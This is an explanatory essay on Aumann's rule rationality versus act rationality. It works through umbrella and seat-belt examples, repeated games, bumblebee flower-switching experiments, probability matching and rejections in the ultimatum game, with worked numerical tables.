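# Rule rationality versus act rationality in economic and game-theoretic behaviour

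## What it means to choose a rule rather than an act

Act rationality and rule rationality are two standards for judging how well a decision-maker chooses. An act-rational person chooses the best act in each situation. A rule-rational person follows the rule that does best on average over the situations to which he applies it, even when it picks a worse act in a particular one. The game theorist Robert Aumann proposed the distinction to reconcile economic theory, which has long assumed that people promote their own interests as well as they can, with behavioural economics, which has found many cases in which they do not. Aumann thinks both are right, because people follow rules that usually serve them well, and experimenters tend to put them in situations where those rules serve them badly.

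The answer is attractive but a little too easy, because someone who can pick the rule afterwards can make almost any mistake look like a good rule applied in the wrong place. To test the idea on a piece of behaviour, one has to ask what process selected the rule, over which situations, and why the best rule would not always prescribe the best act.

### An umbrella in the desert

Reinhard Selten, a German economist and Nobel laureate, carried an umbrella in all weathers. In a recorded lecture from the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, Aumann reports seeing him carry it in Israel's Negev desert in summer. In Germany, a sunny morning can turn into a wet afternoon. Tired of being caught in the rain, Selten made it a rule always to take the umbrella, and he did not bother to change the rule for a trip to Israel.

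Suppose, using invented numbers, that carrying the umbrella causes 1 unit of nuisance a day and a soaking causes 10. Selten spends 360 days of the year at home in Germany, where it rains on 30% of days, and 5 in the Negev, where it never rains. He could also read a perfect forecast each morning, but reading it and deciding what to do would cause 1 unit of nuisance.

| Rule | Cost per German day | Cost per Negev day | Cost per year |
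|---|---|---|---|
| Always carry | 1 | 1 | 365 |
| Never carry | 3 | 0 | 1,080 |
| Decide every morning | 1.3 | 1 | 473 |
| Carry in Germany, not in the Negev | 1 | 0 | 360, plus the cost of working out the exception |

Leaving the umbrella at home is the better act on 257 days out of 365, but it is by far the worst rule, because each of the 108 wet days brings a loss of 10. Deciding every morning produces the right act every day, but it still does worse than always carrying the umbrella, because the loss from making 365 decisions is greater than the loss they prevent.

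The last row is awkward for Selten. If it costs him fewer than 5 units to notice that he is in a desert, the sensible rule includes an exception for deserts, and carrying an umbrella in the Negev is a mistake. Aumann defends him by arguing that the exceptions would never end, since Selten would next have to find out how the weather changes in Venezuela. Aumann gives the same reason for fastening his own seat belt to drive around the block at 10 km/h. In the time it took to work out whether the trip was long enough to need a belt, he could have made it three times. The argument is convincing for seat belts but rather less so for deserts. Whether such behaviour counts as rational depends on which rules one assumes are available, and at what cost.

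### The two standards in symbols

A situation s occurs with probability P(s). The distribution P describes the selection environment, meaning how often each situation came up where a rule evolved, or where someone learned it or trained a system to follow it. An agent who takes act a in situation s gets the payoff u(s, a). A rule, or policy, r assigns an act r(s) to each situation s, and it assigns the same act to situations the agent can't tell apart. R is the set of feasible rules.

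An act-rational agent chooses, in each s, the act a\*(s) for which u(s, a) is highest. A rule-rational agent follows the rule r in R for which the average

E[u(s, r(s))] = Σ P(s) · u(s, r(s))

is highest, where the sum runs over all situations. This is an ex ante judgement: it ranks rules before anyone knows which situation will arise.

Aumann's own wording is looser. In the slides for the talk *Rule Rationality vs. Act Rationality*, Aumann asks for a rule "that's best on the whole, or usually, but not necessarily always". In a later set, *Rule Rationality*, Aumann (2017) counts a rule as optimal if no other rule yields a better result in most situations. Doing best on average and doing best in most situations are different tests. Never carrying an umbrella gives a better result than always carrying one in most situations, but a much worse result on average. The average test explains why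 people carry umbrellas and wear seat belts.

Now suppose that every mapping from situations to acts is feasible, and that payoffs depend on nothing but the situation and the act. Then the two standards agree. For any rule r and any situation s,

u(s, a\*(s)) ≥ u(s, r(s)),

because a\*(s) is the best act there. Multiply both sides by P(s), add up over all situations, and the result is

E[u(s, a\*(s))] ≥ E[u(s, r(s))].

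The mapping a\* is one of the feasible rules, so it is the best rule. Another rule can at most tie with it, either by choosing equally good acts or by choosing worse ones only in situations whose probability is zero.

A short proof shows that if rules could be as detailed as one liked, required no resources to apply and had no effects beyond the acts they produce, the best rule would be "do whatever is best each time". Anyone who explains an odd act by a good rule therefore needs to say which of these assumptions fails.

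### Four sources of a gap

The simplest possibility is that the feasible rules are coarse, or that deciding takes effort. An agent who cannot keep a separate act in mind for every situation has to group situations together, and even the best grouping will give the wrong act in some of them. Alternatively, a fine-grained rule may be available but take effort to run. If c(r) is the utility lost to the effort of running rule r, the best rule maximises E[u(s, r(s))] − c(r). A crude rule with a small c can then be the best one, just as always carrying the umbrella was better than reading the forecast.

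Rule and act rationality can also diverge because the rule itself has effects. Suppose a gang kidnaps a member of a wealthy family. The family loses 40 if it pays and 100 if it refuses, so paying is the better act. But suppose also that gangs strike with a probability of 10% a year if they know that the family pays, and 1% if they know that it never does. The expected yearly loss is then 4 for a family that pays and 1 for a family that refuses. The rule changes how likely each situation is, so P(s) becomes P(s | r). This requires the gangs to know the rule before the family acts. If they could judge the family only by its past acts, the added risk of kidnapping would be a consequence of paying. An act-rational family would take that into account, and might refuse too. A rule can also have effects of its own when many people share it. The economist John Harsanyi relied on this in defending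 rule utilitarianism, the doctrine that people should follow the rules that are best for society as a whole.

A rule can also fail when the environment changes. One of Aumann's examples is "Eat when you are hungry", which is usually a good rule. He calls hunger the rule's mechanism, because it gets people to follow the rule without thinking about their need for energy. After the Second World War, some concentration camp survivors ate as much as they were hungry for when they were freed, and died of it. Such situations were too rare to shape the rule. In the extreme case, where the probability P(s) of a situation is zero, a rule can do arbitrarily badly in that situation without lowering its average payoff.

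Aumann gave a milder example in a conversation with his colleague Sergiu Hart, which Hart (2005) published as *An Interview with Robert Aumann*. Some hours after the polls closed in an Israeli election, 90% of a sample told pollsters that they had voted, while 68% of the electorate had. Aumann attributes the difference to a rule of pleasing the people one deals with, which people go on following with a pollster who can do nothing for them. (People who vote may also be readier to talk to pollsters, which would explain part of the difference without any rule.)

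The process that selects a rule may also maximise something other than the agent's own payoff in the case at hand. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, whether or not it makes anyone happier. A firm that promotes its sales staff on yearly turnover will end up with managers whose habits raise turnover, including habits that don't benefit the managers. The selected rule then maximises E[v(s, r(s))] for some v other than the agent's payoff u, and the agent loses by following it where u and v favour different acts.

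These gaps differ in whether they justify keeping the rule. Someone for whom deciding takes a lot of time or effort, or whose rule others can see, would pick the rule if he could choose in advance. If a rule is left over from another environment or serves some other objective, its history explains why the agent follows it but gives him no reason to continue. The gaps also differ in how long they last. Aumann expects that if Selten settled in Israel, and had picked up the umbrella habit unconsciously, he would probably lose it. The gap does not fade with time where the selecting process keeps rewarding v.

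### A little game theory

Most of the disputed examples involve other people, so analysing them requires some game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Ann and Ben have agreed to exchange goods by post. Each can send the promised goods (cooperate) or an empty box (defect). The first number in each cell is Ann's payoff and the second is Ben's.

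| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Ann defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Ann gains by defecting whatever Ben does. She gets 5 instead of 3 if he cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if he defects. The same goes for Ben, so both defect and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 from an honest exchange. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. All this assumes a one-shot game, in which Ann and Ben will not meet again and learn nothing about each other's past.

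In a repeated game the same players meet many times, so each can later reward or punish what the other does now. Suppose there is always a 90% chance of another exchange, and both follow the rule "cooperate until the other defects, then defect for ever". If Ann keeps cooperating, she can expect 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 in total. If she sends an empty box now, she gets 5 at once and 1 in every later exchange, for an expected total of 5 + 9 = 14, so she cooperates out of self-interest. If the probability of another exchange is q, she can expect 3/(1 − q) from cooperating and 5 + q/(1 − q) from defecting, so cooperating is at least as good whenever q is at least one half. If both players know which round will be the last, both will defect in it. Neither then has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

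The folk theorem generalises the example. If a pattern of play gives each player an average payoff above the 1 he or she can secure by defecting, then sufficiently patient players can get those same average payoffs in some equilibrium of the repeated game. Aumann chose the name because the theorem, like a folk song, has no clear author. In 1959 he published a deeper, related theorem. In what he called a very simplistic summary, he told Hart that the paper showed that cooperation in the one-shot game corresponds to selfish equilibrium behaviour in the repeated one. However, defecting for ever is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, and the folk theorem gives no way to tell which equilibrium the players will reach.

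In game theory, a strategy is a rule that gives an act for every position the game might reach. Nash equilibrium compares whole strategies ex ante, and so puts no weight on positions that never come up. If the family's refusal to pay ransoms deters every gang, family and gangs are in a Nash equilibrium, even though the family would rather pay if a kidnapping did happen. Nash equilibrium therefore allows a rule that would be bad to follow if the situation it covers arose. Selten introduced a stricter test, subgame perfection, which requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium from every position onward, including those nobody expects to reach. The policy of refusal fails this test because a family that decides afresh with a relative in captivity will pay. Subgame perfection is close to act rationality, since it judges each choice at the point where the player has to make it.

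### Aumann's proposal, from survey to synthesis

Aumann came to the subject through repeated games. He told Hart that revenge may look irrational on a single occasion but can be worthwhile in the long run, because the person who suffers it will behave better next time. If people form habits like this in lasting relationships and keep to them among strangers, their behaviour in a one-shot laboratory game will look like a mistake.

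The phrase "rule rationality" comes from a survey of bounded rationality, the study of decision-makers with limited powers of calculation. The survey began as a memorial lecture at Northwestern University in 1986, and Kellogg School of Management's *Robert J. Aumann* page lists further versions at Stanford in 1989, Monterey in 1992 and Stony Brook in 1994. The text of the lecture, published online as *Rationality and Bounded Rationality (1986)* (2013), opens with two objections to economic models: most people do not go through their options and consciously pick the best one, and often they could not do so if they tried. The abstract of a later version, Aumann's *Rationality and Bounded Rationality* (1995), lists "rule rationality" as opposed to "act rationality" among its topics, along with players modelled as Turing machines. The survey was published in print in 1997, and its part on evolution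 included the idea, according to a review of *Rationality and bounded rationality*.

By the time of the interview, in September 2004, Aumann was using the idea against behavioural economics. He thought behavioural economists were attacking a straw man, because nobody had claimed that people calculate each decision. The claim, which he traces to Milton Friedman in the 1950s, was that people behave as if they did. Werner Güth, who ran the best-known of the disputed experiments, found perfect rationality inadequate even for explaining behaviour. In *Perfect or Bounded Rationality*, Güth and Kliemt (2004) argue from simple bargaining and reward experiments that it cannot provide a true explanation of social behaviour.

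Rule rationality improves on a bare "as if" because it points to a process in which people try things, make mistakes and adjust. But Aumann describes this process loosely, saying in the recording from the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings that rules form "either by learning or by evolution or by copying or whatever". Learning, evolution and copying select for different things and over different situations, so his description leaves out most of what one would want to know about how rules form.

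*Rule-rationality versus act-rationality* (2008), a discussion paper from the Hebrew University's Center for the Study of Rationality, is devoted to the idea. Aumann had come to present it as a Hegelian synthesis of classical economics (the thesis) and behavioural economics (the antithesis). His favourite example is the 2002 Nobel prize in economics. Half went to Vernon Smith, who found that prices in laboratory markets came very close to their theoretical values, and half to Daniel Kahneman, who with Amos Tversky studied the rules of thumb that lead people into systematic error. In Aumann's view, Smith had studied the usual case and Kahneman the exception.

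*A synthesis of behavioural and mainstream economics* (Aumann, 2019), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, argues that behavioural rules, like physical features, are products of evolution. Because evolution works on common situations, the rules may do poorly in "exceptional or contrived scenarios". Aumann's claim has since become bolder. At Lindau in August 2022, he argued that rules of thumb are almost always beneficial because they evolved, whether biologically or culturally, as Skuse (2022) reports in *Economics Embracing our Warts and All Selves*. The abstract of Aumann's Lindau lecture of 27 August 2025, *The Evolution of Economic Behaviour* (Aumann, 2025), mentions failure only in contrived scenarios and no longer includes exceptional ones.

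That is hard to reconcile with a case that another laureate, Daniel McFadden, presented at the same 2022 meeting. Members of Medicare Part D, the American drug-insurance scheme for older people, can choose among about 50 plans each year. About 90% keep the plan they have, even when their medical needs or the plan's costs have changed substantially. McFadden's team estimated that this inattention adds about 20% to what members spend on prescription drugs, Skuse reports. No experimenter designed this market to trick people. A defender of Aumann could reply that reading through fifty plans is work, and that sticking with what one has may be a good rule over a lifetime of purchases. But if a national insurance scheme counts as a contrived scenario, so does much of modern life, and the claim that rules usually work well then covers far fewer situations than it seemed to.

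Aumann has consistently offered rule rationality as a description of how people behave, not as a recommendation. When asked at Lindau about its implications for how people ought to act, he answered that there are none. His test case is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts the division or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. He would tell a student offered 20 marks out of 100 to take the money, though he admits that he might not do so himself. He calls it "foolish" to stick to a rule where one can see that it fails, unless working out each case is more trouble than it is worth.

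That exception agrees with the umbrella arithmetic, which counted the effort of deciding as a real loss. It also makes the umbrella an odd example for the theory, because Selten adopted his rule deliberately and could have said why. Aumann himself says this is rare, and people and bees follow most of the rules he has in mind without having chosen them.

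## Bees that keep visiting empty flowers and people who match probabilities

Neither a bee choosing flowers nor a person predicting which light will flash has an opponent, so reputation and bluffing have no effect. All that matters is how well the rule fits the environment.

### Bertsch's bees

In the recording from the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, Aumann describes an experiment by the German entomologist Andreas Bertsch in about 1985. Bertsch released young bees onto a field of artificial flowers, discs with a central tube that he could fill with nectar or leave dry. For the first week or two (Aumann is unsure how long), only the blue flowers held nectar, and the bees learned to visit them. Then Bertsch moved the nectar to the yellow flowers. The bees kept returning to the blue ones, never tried a yellow one, and starved to death.

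Aumann explains this with a "learning window", a period early in life when an animal can learn something that it cannot learn later. He compares it to speech, which a child who has not learned it by the age of ten or so will never learn. The bees' rule is to learn which flowers give nectar and then go to those, and the window makes them follow it. He argues that evolution did not equip bees to change their minds because in an open field the flowers that gave nectar in week two go on giving it. His explanation attributes the gap between rule and act to a changed environment, one of the four sources of such gaps.

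The experiment is hard to assess because Aumann labels it "unpublished" in his slides, and his account doesn't include the species or number of bees. Published experiments with a similar switch have had different results.

Raine and Chittka (2012), in *No Trade-Off between Learning Speed and Associative Flexibility in Bumblebees*, trained 90 bumblebees from six colonies, one bee at a time. Only the yellow flowers held sugar water until the bee had made at least 100 choices, and then only the blue ones did. After the change, the bees still directed between 82% and 95% of their choices to yellow, depending on the colony, until they first fed from a blue flower. In three of the colonies, this phase lasted 37 to 47 choices on average. The bees then adapted quickly. Those from the fastest colony needed 5 more visits on average to make 80% of their eventual improvement, and those from the slowest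 needed 33. Eighty of the 90 bees completed the switch, four stopped foraging too early, and six never fed from a blue flower, much as Aumann says of Bertsch's bees.

Baracchi, Marples and colleagues (2017), in *Nicotine in floral nectar pharmacologically influences bumblebee learning of floral features*, found the same initial stubbornness. After a switch, untreated bumblebees chose correctly on only 9% of their first ten visits, but improved over the 70 visits of the test. Bees that had earlier drunk sugar water with 50 parts per million of nicotine were much slower to switch. Plants benefit from faithful visitors, so a plant that puts nicotine in its nectar might be exploiting the bee's rule. However, 50 parts per million is more than natural nectar contains, and natural doses had no statistically significant effect on switching.

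These results don't disprove Aumann's story. The bees trained for hours rather than weeks, so a window could still close later in life. Bumblebees also innately prefer blue, so Raine and Chittka's bees had an easier switch than Bertsch's, which had to give blue up.

But the published work undermines Aumann's explanation of why bees would have such a window. As Raine and Chittka point out, the average reward from a flower species can change rapidly within a day, as plants produce nectar and other insects drink it. Bertsch's switch was therefore an abrupt version of a change bees meet all the time, and a bee that could learn only in its first two weeks would do badly in an ordinary meadow. Fast learning doesn't seem to make bees inflexible either, since the colonies that learned yellow fastest were also the fastest to unlearn it. If Bertsch's bees really did starve, that is harder to explain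 by rule rationality than Aumann supposed.

### Checking the poorer flower

A bee could protect itself against a switch by trying the other colour now and then, and bumblebees do this. Keasar, Rashkovich and colleagues (2002), in *Bees in two-armed bandit situations*, let 72 bumblebees make 300 visits each to blue and yellow flowers that refilled with set probabilities. When one colour always refilled and the other never did, the bees went almost exclusively to the first. When both colours sometimes refilled, most bees kept visiting both. The proportion of visits that a bee made to one colour was roughly the proportion of its rewards that came from there. (Part of that agreement is automatic, since a bee that visits only blue flowers gets all its sugar from blue ones.)

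The bees may keep checking the poorer colour in case the rewards change. If so, they should check it less often when it is much poorer, because they are then less likely to be wrong about which colour is better. Keasar and colleagues derived this prediction from a cost-benefit model, and their bees' behaviour matched it.

But a simple learning rule could produce the same behaviour. In the researchers' simulation, each colour has a strength between 0 and 1. After every visit, the strength of the chosen colour moves 2% of the way towards 1 if the flower was full, or towards 0 if it was empty. The simulated bee then picks a colour with a probability proportional to its strength. If blue flowers are full on 80% of visits and yellow ones on 40%, the strengths drift towards 0.8 and 0.4, and the bee chooses blue about 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or two-thirds, of the time. The simulation reproduced the main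 trends in the data, although it doesn't represent the chance that conditions will change.

Raine and Chittka also tested whether bees visit poorer flowers to gather information. If so, bees that made more of these visits should have switched faster when the colours were reversed. The researchers found no such benefit and concluded that the visits were errors. Natural selection may still have favoured this way of learning because it keeps bees checking poorer flowers, but we cannot tell from the visits alone whether it did.

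### Guessing the next light

People behave much like the bees. Suppose a light flashes red on 70% of trials and green on 30%, in random order, and someone has to guess the colour before each flash. Many people guess red about 70% of the time, which psychologists call probability matching. Their guesses are right with probability

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58,

while someone who always guessed red would be right 70% of the time. There is nothing to gain from a compromise. If a person guesses red with probability g, the chance of being right is 0.7g + 0.3(1 − g) = 0.3 + 0.4g, which rises all the way to g = 1.

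Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy explain in *A Re-Examination of Probability Matching and Rational Choice* that rational choice requires people to end up always choosing the better option, but earlier research had commonly found that they matched probabilities instead. Some people do even worse than they would by matching. In one experiment in *Does Explicit Expectation Really Affect Preparation?*, participants would have been right 60% of the time if they had always predicted the most common stimulus, but they were right only 42% of the time.

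People who get feedback and practice in such tasks, however, shift from matching towards always choosing the better option, according to *Introducing a Method for Calculating the Allocation of Attention*. In that paper's experiment, people divided their attention between two rows of a display and made the same shift in far fewer trials. In five of the six conditions where one row was more likely to hold the answer, the typical participant ended up closer to attending only to that row than to matching. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* disputes that humans and other primates match by default. Many people who fall short of always choosing the better option may be "over-matching", choosing it more often than it turns out to be correct but not every time.

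*Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching* attributes matching to two habits, trying the other option to see what happens and giving too much weight to the latest results. Aumann defends the second habit in the recording from the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, where he points out that computers list the most recently used files first because recent items are usually the ones that matter. Someone who suspects that the odds are drifting should pay more attention to recent flashes and should also check the other colour.

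However, some people match probabilities even when they have nothing to explore and no recent results to go on. Rubinstein (2002) asked two classes of students to guess the colours of five cards in sealed envelopes. The students made all their guesses at once, so they could not have been testing whether the odds had changed. Green was the most likely colour, so the best answer was green for every envelope, but only 42% of one class and 38% of the other gave it. About 30% of the students spread their guesses roughly in proportion to the odds, guessing two greens, a blue, a yellow and a brown.

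A simpler account fits these students better. Koehler and James (2009), in *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty*, describe matching as the result of a quick intuition. If a light is green three times out of four, people expect three greens in the next four flashes. That expectation is sound, but they then use it to decide how many times to guess green, which is a different question. On this view, matching is a mistake in reasoning, though the habit of quickly forming expectations is generally useful.

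### Environments in which matching pays

Aumann's slides list probability matching among the behaviours that are rational as rules. This is right only if matching does well in some environment that people or their ancestors faced.

*Behavioural Correlate of Choice Confidence in a Discrete Trial Paradigm* mentions two possible explanations for matching. If the odds change over time, it is useful to keep sampling the option that used to be worse. And if a reward stays in place until someone collects it, the best behaviour comes close to matching. An example with two flowers and invented numbers shows why. Each turn, an empty rich flower refills with probability 0.7 and an empty poor one with probability 0.3, and both keep their nectar until the bee arrives. A bee that always visits the rich flower finds nectar on 70% of its visits. A bee that visits the poor flower every fourth turn finds nectar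 there 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76% of the time. The rich flower has then had an extra turn to refill, so the next visit to it succeeds 91% of the time. The other two visits succeed 70% of the time, which brings the overall rate to 77%. This second explanation doesn't apply when people guess the colour of a flashing light, because a red that fails to appear on one turn isn't stored for the next.

A third candidate is stranger, because the rule spreads even though it lowers each individual's chance of survival. Suppose 70% of years are wet and 30% are dry, at random. Type A animals survive only in wet years, type B animals survive only in dry years, and every survivor leaves two offspring. A gene makes each carrier type A with probability f and type B otherwise. No carrier can tell whether the year will be wet or dry.

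Any one carrier is better off as type A, which gives it a 70% chance of survival instead of 30%. But all the carriers live through the same weather. In a wet year their number changes by a factor of 2f, and in a dry year by a factor of 2(1 − f). Over many years these factors multiply, so the gene's long-run fate depends on the average logarithm of growth:

0.7 log(2f) + 0.3 log(2(1 − f)).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.7/f = 0.3/(1 − f), so the gene that does best in the long run has f = 0.7, which matches the odds.

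| Share of type A | Expected growth factor in any one year | Long-run growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| 90% | 1.32 | 0.93 |
| 100% | 1.40 | 0 |

The bottom row explains the puzzle. A gene that makes every carrier type A has the highest expected growth, but that average comes from a few lucky histories with no dry years. The chance of ten wet years in a row is under 3%, and the first dry year wipes the gene out. Each carrier of the matching gene has a lower chance of survival, 58% instead of 70%, but the carriers never all die at once. The same two percentages appear in the guessing game. In terms of the four gaps, selection here maximises the growth of the gene's line instead of the carrier's own prospects.

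The result depends on all carriers facing the same weather each year. If each one lived on its own hillside with its own weather, about 70% of type A and 30% of type B would survive every year. A large population would then grow at the rate in the middle column, and the gene for 100% type A would outgrow the others. The result also depends on how many offspring the wrong type leaves. If a carrier of the wrong type still left one, the growth factors would be 1 + f in wet years and 2 − f in dry ones, and the gene for 100% type A would again grow fastest.

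The argument doesn't apply directly to Keasar's bees or to people guessing at lights either. The nectar from a bee's 300 visits adds up, and one empty flower doesn't cancel the rest. Prizes in a guessing game add up too. The claim that humans inherited a tendency to match from ancestors who shared droughts and floods, and that it still affects trivial choices, would need evidence that those ancestors faced such shared risks in the choices that shaped the tendency. The arithmetic doesn't provide that evidence.

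### Can any mistake be excused this way?

Matching would do well in several situations that have little else in common. In one the odds change over time, in another rewards remain available until they are collected, and in a third the same weather affects everyone. Aumann's slides add a fourth, choosing a route to work, which he credits to Drèze. The reasoning is presumably that the quickest road would jam if everyone always took it.

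The most serious objection to rule rationality is that, for any mistake, one can invent an environment in which it would have been a good rule. A person who always guessed green in the experiment with the light would do well in a world where green was the more common colour. Aumann's longer list of rule-rational behaviour includes anchoring (letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate), the endowment effect (valuing a thing more because one owns it) and the conjunction fallacy (judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone). Each may have a good explanation, but rule rationality does not provide it if it could have explained the opposite errors just as easily.

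One can test the claim by measuring the environment independently of the behaviour, then checking whether the behaviour changes when the environment does. Keasar and colleagues came fairly close, because they set the rewards themselves and used a model to predict how the bees would respond, a prediction that could have been wrong. But they tested how bees adjust within a few hours, not what evolution selected. Testing that would require measuring how often nectar moves between flower species in different habitats and checking whether bees from the more changeable habitats switch faster. Raine and Chittka provide some of the evidence needed. They found large differences between colonies in switching speed, which they attribute mostly to genes, and in earlier fieldwork their slowest-learning colonies had collected about 40% less nectar than the fastest. However, all the colonies in the switching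 experiment came from one commercial breeder, so they could not link those differences to habitats.

According to *Does Explicit Expectation Really Affect Preparation?*, the psychologist Gallistel suggested that probability matching is a "hard-wired" policy that keeps an animal sampling in a changing world. But people shift towards the better option as they practise with fixed odds, when a hard-wired policy should persist. This counts against the strong version of his claim and fits better with a habit that people learned elsewhere and can unlearn.

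### Ecological rationality

Vernon Smith, whom Aumann credits with studying the usual case, draws a related distinction between two kinds of rational order in his Nobel lecture, *Constructivist and Ecological Rationality in Economics* (2002). Constructivist rationality is the use of conscious reasoning to design rules and institutions. Ecological rationality is the order that emerges from cultural and biological evolution without anyone designing it, as in norms, traditions and markets. Like Aumann, Smith thinks deliberation takes too much effort to use all the time. For example, a shopper would take far too long to compare every affordable combination of groceries.

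Smith also has some sympathy for Aumann's complaint about contrived experiments, and accuses behavioural economists of deliberately searching "in the tails of distributions" for departures from the standard model. But the evidence he describes is more mixed than Aumann implies by writing on his slides that Smith "showed that people are rational". Smith reports that people often achieve more than rational analysis predicts when they deal anonymously in pairs, about as much in ordinary supply-and-demand markets, and less when they trade assets.

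The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues use the same term more narrowly. In a definition Smith quotes, they call a heuristic ecologically rational to the degree that it is "adapted to the structure of an environment". One can read this as a claim about fit alone, and test it by running the rule in the environment and counting how often it succeeds. Aumann has to show both that the rule does well in some environment and that people follow it because evolution or learning selected it there. Matching does well when rewards stay in place until collected, but that does not explain why Rubinstein's students guessed two greens, a blue, a yellow and a brown.

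Two recent papers by the economist Avner Seror study rules directly and cite Aumann, so at first they look like the missing test. In *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026), Seror asks how few simple rules can account for people's choices between pairs of lotteries. Each rule recommends one lottery based on a single feature, such as its best outcome or its most likely one. Seror assigns each choice to a rule that would have recommended it, concentrating the choices on as few rules as possible. The index is the sum of the squares of the rules' shares of the choices, so it equals 1 if a single rule accounts for every choice.

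In the largest dataset, with 686 people, the index averaged 0.545. Two rules that simply pick the left or the right lottery already guarantee a score of about 0.52, which leaves an average excess of 0.028. This excess is small, but for 61.5% of the participants the index was higher than a fitted version of prospect theory (Kahneman and Tversky's model of risky choice) could account for. Three rules recovered 82% of the excess: go by the most striking difference in payoffs, compare the most likely payoffs, and avoid the largest regret.

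*A Random Rule Model* (Seror, 2026) lets the weight on each of twelve rules vary with the features of the choice. The model predicts people's choices across thousands of lottery pairs almost as well as the best neural-network benchmark. As the trade-off between the two lotteries becomes more complex, people rely less on avoiding regret and more on striking differences or on picking a side.

So there is some evidence that people use a few rules and switch between them as the problem changes. But the "environment" in Seror's model is the pair of lotteries a person is choosing between, not the mix of situations in which people acquired their rules. Neither paper measures what selected the rules. The largest dataset also includes many lotteries designed to bring out known anomalies, so it is a poor guide to the risks people usually face. A test of Aumann's claim would score the rules on a representative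 sample of everyday risks, such as insurance policies and job offers, and check whether people switch rules when those risks change.

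## Rejecting low offers in the ultimatum game

A responder in the ultimatum game knows exactly what each choice will bring, unlike a bee at an empty flower, which doesn't know where the nectar has gone. The responder gets the share he was offered if he accepts, and neither player gets anything if he refuses. A responder who cares only about money and will never deal with the proposer again does best to accept any positive offer.

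A proposer who expects this will offer as little as possible. This outcome is the game's subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player makes their best choice at every point the game might reach. If they are dividing 10 marks in steps of 10 pfennigs, the responder gets at most 10 pfennigs.

But the game has many other Nash equilibria. Suppose the responder would refuse anything below 4 marks and the proposer offers 4. The proposer can't gain by offering less, because the responder would refuse, or by offering more. The responder can't gain either, because he gets his 4 marks and loses nothing by being ready to refuse less as long as nobody offers less. The same reasoning works for any other division. Like the family whose refusal to pay ransoms deters every gang, the responder never has to carry out the refusal that the equilibrium depends on.

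### What people offer and refuse

*An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982) reported the first experiment with this game. Lecture slides by the economist Falk, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, summarise its 21 games. The sums to divide ranged from 4 to 10 marks. Inexperienced proposers offered 37% on average, and seven offered half. A week later, the average offer was 32%, only two proposers offered half, and responders refused five of the 21 offers.

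Aumann's account, in the recording from the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, gets the shares about right but overstates the sums. In his version, players divide 100 marks, most responders get 35 or more, and some refuse 20. The average of 37% fits this well enough, though the second week's 32% fits less well. But the real sums were at most a tenth as large. Aumann says that 10 marks buys a lot of beer, but a fifth of the money in Güth's experiment was at most 2 marks. A student who gives up 2 marks to make a point is much less puzzling than one who gives up 20.

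Offers and refusals vary together between countries. *Rationality and Emotions in Ultimatum Bargaining* (Zamir, 2000) describes an experiment that Zamir, Alvin Roth and two colleagues published in 1991. People in the United States, Yugoslavia, Israel and Japan divided 1,000 points in each of ten rounds. By the last round, the most common offer was 500 in the United States and Yugoslavia and 400 in Israel, while 400 and 450 tied in Japan. In the first three countries, the most common offer also earned proposers the most on average, given how often responders there refused each amount. In Japan, the offer that earned the most was 450.

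Low offers earned little in the American data because responders accepted only 4 of the 15 offers of 300 points. Proposers kept 700 points when such an offer was accepted, so they averaged about 187 points (700 × 4/15). Offering half would have earned more, an average of 200 points, even if responders had accepted only two times in five. One student in Jerusalem understood subgame perfection very well but did worse than anyone else in the room. He complained to Zamir that he had earned nothing because the other players were stupid enough to refuse money.

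### Pride as the mechanism of a rule

Aumann argues that responders reject low offers because they follow the rule "don't let people kick you in the stomach". In ordinary life, someone who accepts a fifth of the money becomes known as a sucker, and others will exploit him. Pride, self-respect, and the urge for revenge get people to follow the rule, much as hunger gets them to eat. Aumann wants to explain why people have such feelings, beyond saying that the student refused because he felt insulted.

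An invented example shows how a rule of refusing low offers could be profitable. A woman often bargains over 100 units. In nine out of ten dealings, other people learn what she accepts. They offer 10 if they know she takes anything, and 40 if they know she refuses anything less. In the tenth dealing, a stranger who knows nothing about her offers 20, and nobody else will learn how she answered.

| Rule | Average gain per dealing |
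|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11 |
| Refuse anything below 40 | 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 0 = 36 |
| Refuse anything below 40, unless nobody will hear | 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 20 = 38 |

Refusing low offers is worth 25 units per dealing to a responder, and accepting them when the dealing is secret adds only 2. If finding out whether others will hear about a dealing takes more than 2 units of effort, or if she would sometimes guess wrong and ruin her reputation, she does best to refuse every low offer.

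In the laboratory, however, the experimenter has already done that work. The players sit in separate rooms, don't know each other, and interact only once. An umbrella owner would have to find out about the weather in Venezuela, but a responder only has to listen to the instructions, so the effort of deciding can't explain why he rejects a low offer. Aumann's explanation has to rely on feelings here, because an insult can make someone angry even when he knows that nobody is watching.

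Zamir, who discussed the subject with Aumann, reports Aumann's view that practically all behaviour in the ultimatum game is rational when seen as part of a larger evolutionary game. Zamir doesn't disagree, but notes that he had not seen a formal proof. The table above isn't a formal proof either, because it assumes that people can learn what the woman accepts and adjust their offers.

### Norms from everyday bargaining

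The British economist Ken Binmore also traces refusals to everyday life, but he sees the rule as shared by a group. In *Why do people cooperate?*, Binmore (2006) argues that the way an experimenter presents a game triggers a social norm that new players are used to following elsewhere, and that these players aren't maximising anything. By the folk theorem, the repeated games of everyday life have many equilibria, and Binmore thinks norms evolved so that people could settle on the same one. A norm can last only if it selects a Nash equilibrium of the everyday game, but the same behaviour may not be an equilibrium in the laboratory.

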